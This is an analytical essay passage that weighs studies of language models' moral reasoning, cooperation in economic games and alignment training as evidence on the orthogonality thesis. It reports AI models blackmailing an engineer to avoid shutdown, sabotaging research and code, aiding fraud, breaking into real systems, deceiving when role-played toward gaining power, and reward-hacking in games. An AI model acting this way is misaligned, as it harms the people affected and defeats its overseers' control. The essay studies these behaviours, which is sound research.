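Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to acquire resources and to stop others from interfering, since both make the goal easier to achieve. A machine whose final goal was to calculate the digits of pi could be dangerous without any ill will, because people were using electricity that it could use for calculating.

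*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes that evolution on Earth produced all known intelligent minds, and that this fact can support opposite conclusions. Minds that came about in another way might have very different motives. Or high intelligence might be so hard to produce that engineers will have to imitate evolution or copy brains, in which case machines will have motives much like ours. The essay also suggests that most advanced machines could turn out friendly simply because most developers want them to be. That would make benevolent machines more likely without supporting the convergence claim, because the benevolence would come from the developers' choices rather than the machines' reasoning.

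Railton thinks that much of his argument applies beyond humans, because any group of learners gains from trust and cooperation. But he also recommends giving machines curiosity and a default willingness to trust and cooperate, and letting them "grow up socially" among humans. This suggests that he doesn't expect intelligence to be enough by itself, since he wants designers to supply some of what human children start with.

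Evidence from machines avoids the problem of applying findings about humans to machines, and Dung uses some to support his view that machines may differ from humans. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward, and a system learns by trial and error to get as much of it as possible. The method works for a very wide range of rewards. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points forever by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. They became very skilled at this pointless task, but the skill did not lead them to look for a better goal.

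These systems are far too simple to reflect on what they are doing, so Müller and Cannon could fairly say that they lack general intelligence. Dung himself leaves open whether engineers could train a machine to handle a wide range of real-world problems using any reward they chose. If only some rewards work, high intelligence would limit which goals a machine could have. Researchers can investigate this by training equally capable systems toward different goals and comparing how they behave. They can't run a comparable experiment on humans, because nobody can raise a child without drives or caregivers to see what reasoning does on its own.

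## Moral reasoning and behavior in language models

Language models come closer than anything else to that missing experiment. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can give one the same dilemma a hundred times, switch its step-by-step reasoning on or off, or retrain it and see what changes. This lets them test two links of the argument, from reasoning capacity to moral reasoning and from moral reasoning to conduct, in a system that has no body and had no childhood.

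### Where a model's moral answers come from

Developers make language models in two main steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, including sermons, advice columns and moral philosophy. In post-training, developers train it to give answers they approve of. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also uses a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

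A model that handles the Heinz dilemma well may have reasoned its way to the answer, or it may have learned what thoughtful people tend to write about Heinz or which answers its developers reward. Good conduct in a language model is therefore not evidence that reasoning alone produced it. Bad conduct is also ambiguous, because the model may be imitating the many schemers and villains in human writing.

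A clean test would need a model that had learned to reason from material with no moral content and that nobody had trained to behave well. None of the experiments below used such a model. The most informative experiments compare models that share most of their training but differ in how much they reason, or compare capable models from different companies.

### Scoring models on Kohlberg's scale

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz, the runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The researchers asked for a direct answer, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to respond as a moral philosopher. They collected more than 600 answers, and another language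 model assigned each one to a Kohlberg stage.

| Stage | Models' answers | Human adults, by the researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 percent of the models' answers. Larger models tended to score higher, but size explained only about 5 percent of the variance, and every model averaged between 5.00 and 6.00. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. The average was higher when the prompt asked for a philosopher's answer (5.61, up from 5.20), but the difference could be due to chance.

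Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think post-training teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that produces such reasoning in people. That is plausible, but the study is a weak test of it.

One problem is the use of language models as judges. The researchers checked their scoring with three models, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, which gave similar average stages (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35). But developers have trained all three toward the same kind of moral language, so the similar scores may reflect a shared bias toward that language. The judges also had only the written answers, without the follow-up questions used in Kohlberg's interviews.

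The human figures are also rough. Kasat and colleagues cite the 2018 Moral Machine experiment as a source for human moral preferences, but it asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not score anyone by stage. They also put 5 percent of adults at Stage 6, although Kohlberg had dropped that stage from his scoring manual for lack of examples.

Some of the results also contradict each other. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each model's answers were from the human pattern. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 when they do not overlap. They give its range as 0.20 to 0.76 in one place but say in another that every model exceeds 0.60. Stage 4 accounts for 10 percent of answers in the overall results, but the breakdown by model shows it in only two of the 13 models, at about 11 percent each, which would make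 less than 2 percent overall. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the main finding holds either way because nearly all the answers are at the highest stages.

Kasat and colleagues also report that models scored at almost the same stage on every dilemma, and argue that a system that gives identical outputs to different problems isn't reasoning about them. But the outputs differed. Nearly all the models recommended breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all recommended following it in the doctor's dilemma. A human philosopher might also reason at Stage 5 about all six dilemmas and reach different conclusions in different ones.

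Some models gave high-stage reasons for what the researchers considered lower-stage choices. The mismatch was largest in three medium-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. This "moral decoupling" does not show that the reasons were unrelated to the choices, because the analysis treats breaking the rule as the principled choice, while Kohlberg's scorers ignored the choice. A doctor who tells the truth, for example, is following a rule but may have a good Stage 5 reason for doing so. The models were also only saying what someone should do, so this mismatch differs from the human gap between judgment and action.

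The most basic problem with the study is its assumption that real moral reasoning has to develop as it does in people. Kasat and colleagues expected genuine reasoners to improve with size and to resemble human adults, most of whom they place at Stage 4. But there is no obvious reason for a model trained on adults' writing to pass through a phase of caring only about punishment. A model that reasoned better than most people would also differ from the human pattern. The study compared finished models and did not follow any through training, so it could not show how their reasoning developed.

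The researchers acknowledge a related worry, that the highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say. They reply that Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that probably had less of this training, scored lower. But by their own averages it scored 5.33, higher than GPT-4o (5.22) and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B (5.00).

### Human raters and a reasoning switch

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, had 14 models respond as a teacher to 88 dilemmas from school life, such as whether to keep a student's secret when the rules require reporting it. Nine human experts, instead of AI judges, voted on whether each answer belonged to Kohlberg's preconventional (scored 1), conventional (2) or postconventional (3) level.

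Five of the 14 models averaged about 2, the conventional level, in English, but all five scored above 2.8 when they answered in Chinese. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 1.97 in English and 2.92 in Chinese. Kasat and colleagues had placed it well into the postconventional range. If a model had worked out its moral views by reasoning, its level should not change with the language of the question. The differences more likely come from the text the models learned from in each language.

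Jiang and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3-235B, with its reasoning mode on and off. This comparison is better than one between different models because most of the training is the same. Turning reasoning on raised the average level from 2.68 to 2.81, which gives the first link a little support.

Reasoning also made the model's behavior worse on another test. The researchers told the model to play a teacher who was incompetent, offensive, lazy or willing to accept inappropriate requests, then had a student speak to it. The experts judged 68 percent of the replies harmful with reasoning off and 89 percent with reasoning on. For the teacher who accepted inappropriate requests, the figure rose from zero to 56 percent.

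The model may have just become better at playing its assigned role. That would still count against the convergence claim, because the extra reasoning would have served whatever goal the instructions supplied. But the evidence comes from one model in one kind of role, and the gain in moral reasoning was small.

### Training models toward Stage 6

If high-stage reasoning leads to good conduct, training a model to reason at a higher stage should make it behave better. Endo tried this in *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (2026) by training versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 on 50 dilemmas, each with an answer written to express Stage 6 principles such as justice and human dignity. The models first learned to produce these answers, then to prefer them to their original answers.

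Two experts scored the models on 20 new dilemmas. A separate test used 40 prompts that cast the model as a character allowed to deceive people to protect itself or gain power. The tasks included planning how to "eliminate human interference". Reviewers counted an answer as deceptive if the model went along with the request.

| Model | Average stage, before and after | Deceptive answers, before and after |
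|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Japanese) | 4.7, 6.0 | 62.5%, 12.5% |
| GPT-4o (English) | 4.9, 6.0 | 45%, 22.5% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 5.1, 5.6 | still 87.5% after training |
| Llama 3, 3B | 5.0, 5.8 | still 75% after training |
| Qwen3, 32B | 4.8, 5.7 | 22.5%, 37.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 4.5, 5.8 | 40%, 50% |

Every model learned to reason at a higher stage, but only GPT-4o became clearly less deceptive. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, averaged a stage score of 5.8. A model evidently needs very little reasoning capacity to score high if it is trained to produce the right kind of answer.

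The results for GPT-4o can't be attributed to its greater capability, because Endo trained it differently. Endo used OpenAI's tuning service for GPT-4o and assumes that it adjusts the whole model. For the other models, Endo left the original model unchanged and trained a small addition to it. Endo thinks this changed how the models talked but not what drives their behavior. GPT-4o was also trained on its own writing, since it had written the Stage 6 answers.

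Endo's most alarming claim is that Qwen3 learned to use ethical language to justify deception. The increases in deception are small enough to be due to chance, and the main example is unconvincing. When asked to maximize its power and influence, Qwen3-32B proposed to build on universal ethical principles and promote ethical AI in collaboration with humans. This plan for gaining influence isn't obviously deceptive. Endo also did not measure how well the reviewers agreed about what counted as deception. The details deserve some caution because two bibliography entries have notes calling them "plausible" citations, apparently left over from drafting with an AI tool.

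### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Economic games offer a simpler test, because nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds principled. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used several, including a public goods game for four players. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common fund, which doubles the points and divides them equally among all four players. A player who contributes gets back only 50 points from their own contribution, so keeping the 100 always leaves a player with more points. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does.

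GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

Part of this drop may come from how the researchers prompted the reasoning. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The game's instructions had not told the model to earn as much as possible, so it had added that aim itself before deciding.

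Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials and the average share of its points it gave away in the dictator game.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 | 42% |
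| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 23 | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 32% |

The reasoning version was less generous in all four pairs, but by very different amounts. Reasoning nearly eliminated cooperation in Gemini and hardly reduced it in Claude, while DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. The effect of reasoning on cooperation must therefore depend heavily on the rest of a model's training.

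The researchers also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned about five times as much as groups made up entirely of o1. In groups with two of each, cooperation settled below 50 percent. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. The models did not know that the game would continue for ten rounds. If they had known, a purely selfish player with good foresight might be expected to notice these losses and cooperate, as the more intelligent Warwick students did when it was profitable.

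Li and Shirado suggest that the generosity comes from human-feedback training, which rewards considerate answers. They trace the selfishness to reasoning methods that grew out of poker-playing programs, and in poker one player's gain is another's loss. The first suggestion is more convincing than the second, which rests on an analogy. If the first is correct, the models' goodwill would have come from post-training, and reasoning would, if anything, have weakened it.

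These games are a poor measure of callousness, though. The points can't buy anything and the other players may not exist, so keeping the points harms nobody. A model may also treat the game as an economics exam question, where the textbook answer is to defect. People who solved tricky puzzles were also more selfish in the dictator game, but that doesn't show they were worse people.

Later experiments weaken the case that reasoning itself causes the selfishness. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Before each round, players could join a group whose members were able to reward or punish one another. Ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. But OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings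 for how much it reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens on the lowest to 11.1 on the middle and 12.6 on the highest. Even on the highest setting, almost a third of its decisions were to contribute little or nothing, while about two-thirds were to contribute nearly everything.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) looked at tasks where models lost nothing by helping others. Some models still withheld help, and their written reasoning suggests they did it on purpose. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. GPT-4.1-mini rarely refused to help but did badly because it was not good enough at the task. A capable model can therefore fail at cooperation in a way that a weaker one doesn't, by trying to bargain even when it would lose nothing by helping.

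*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that models often cooperate less when they can see more of the earlier rounds of a game. When models reasoned, the decline looked like systematic retaliation. Without reasoning, many models' behavior varied a great deal from run to run, although some Llama models cooperated almost every time in certain games regardless of how much history they saw. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training strengthens the effect of memory.

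### Whether capable models become more alike

If capable reasoners converge on benevolence, models from different companies should behave more alike as they improve, and their shared behavior should be benevolent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games.

The models were fairly similar in skill, scoring from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordinating with a partner and from 0.54 to 0.90 for thinking several moves ahead. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or release date did.

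Newer models were not consistently more cooperative either. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. If better reasoning pushed models toward one way of treating others, both companies' models should have moved in the same direction.

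Some evidence does seem to support the tendency version of the claim, since larger models from the same company and period were often more cooperative. Anthropic's cheaper models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its best ones about 70 percent, and OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4 percent. Part of the gap may come from the opponents, because the cheaper models played against one another as well as against simple programs with fixed strategies, while the best models played only the programs. The best models also had only one trial for each combination of game and program.

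The last round of a ten-round game is especially informative because a player who defects in it can't be punished. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth. Affonso thinks Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and that Gemini used it to build a reputation.

The description of Gemini fits well, but Claude may simply have been copying its partner's last move. Across all rounds, it cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5 percent of the time after its partner had defected. A player who copies the last move would also keep cooperating in the final round with a partner who had just cooperated. Affonso accepts that Claude may just not be inclined to work backward from the end of the game.

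These results fit the orthogonality thesis better than the convergence claim, since models with similar strategic skills treated their partners very differently. They don't establish the thesis, which is far broader. All 25 models learned from much the same human writing, and developers have since released more capable ones. More capable models might still converge, but these showed little sign of it.

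### Teaching models the reasons

Anthropic's researchers have come closest to testing whether moral reasons change what a model does. In 2025 they reported that models from several companies, acting as agents with email and other tools in fictional scenarios, sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of older Claude models.

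Researchers first wrote thousands of scenarios like the ones in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent.

In another set of examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice based on Anthropic's constitution. The AI had no tools and no temptation of its own. Training on this advice reduced misbehavior to around 1 percent, about the same as the best version of direct training, with one twenty-eighth as much text. Unlike direct training, it also improved the model's behavior on a separate and much broader set of tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehavior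 rate was 19 percent.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on both the documents and the stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is some of the best evidence that moral reasoning can change how a machine behaves. The model was trained on advice but tested on actions, so it can't have simply memorized what to do. The training resembles what Hoffman called induction, in which parents explain instead of just punishing.

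But Anthropic supplied the reasons, and Claude did not reason its way to the constitution from some other goal. Developers who wanted a ruthless model could presumably write advice and stories to match, and Kutasov and colleagues offer no evidence that good reasons would work better than bad ones. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model gives the user, because these datasets did not use its step-by-step thinking mode.

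Their explanation of why models misbehave also counts against convergence. They think that when post-training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on habits from pretraining. It treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it in the usual way, which often involves the AI character behaving badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the model had avoided sabotage because it understood why sabotage is wrong, the name should not have made a difference.

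Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to influence a model with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model worse on tests that resembled the documents, but this effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of conversations and agents, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI calls these early negative results and remains hopeful about other versions. The two companies used different models and documents, so each could be right about its own method.

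Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two views are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that worked best and also found that their most direct method generalized badly. Still, a model that had grasped why harming people is wrong should apply that understanding widely, so frequent failures to generalize suggest that training usually instills something narrower.

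Lindsey also warns that what a model writes is becoming a less reliable guide to how it thinks, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Studies that infer a model's motives from its written reasoning, as *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* does, will become harder to trust.

More capable models have continued to misbehave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe leading models that sabotaged code and helped with fraud while acting as agents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. They discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

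Those models were capable enough to break into the systems, so they could probably have understood the evidence that their targets were real. The failure looks more like a lapse in what Rest called moral sensitivity, as with some of the seminary students who were in a hurry. Better moral arguments would not have helped much in either case, because a model that mistakes its targets for a simulation does not recognize that its actions could harm anyone.
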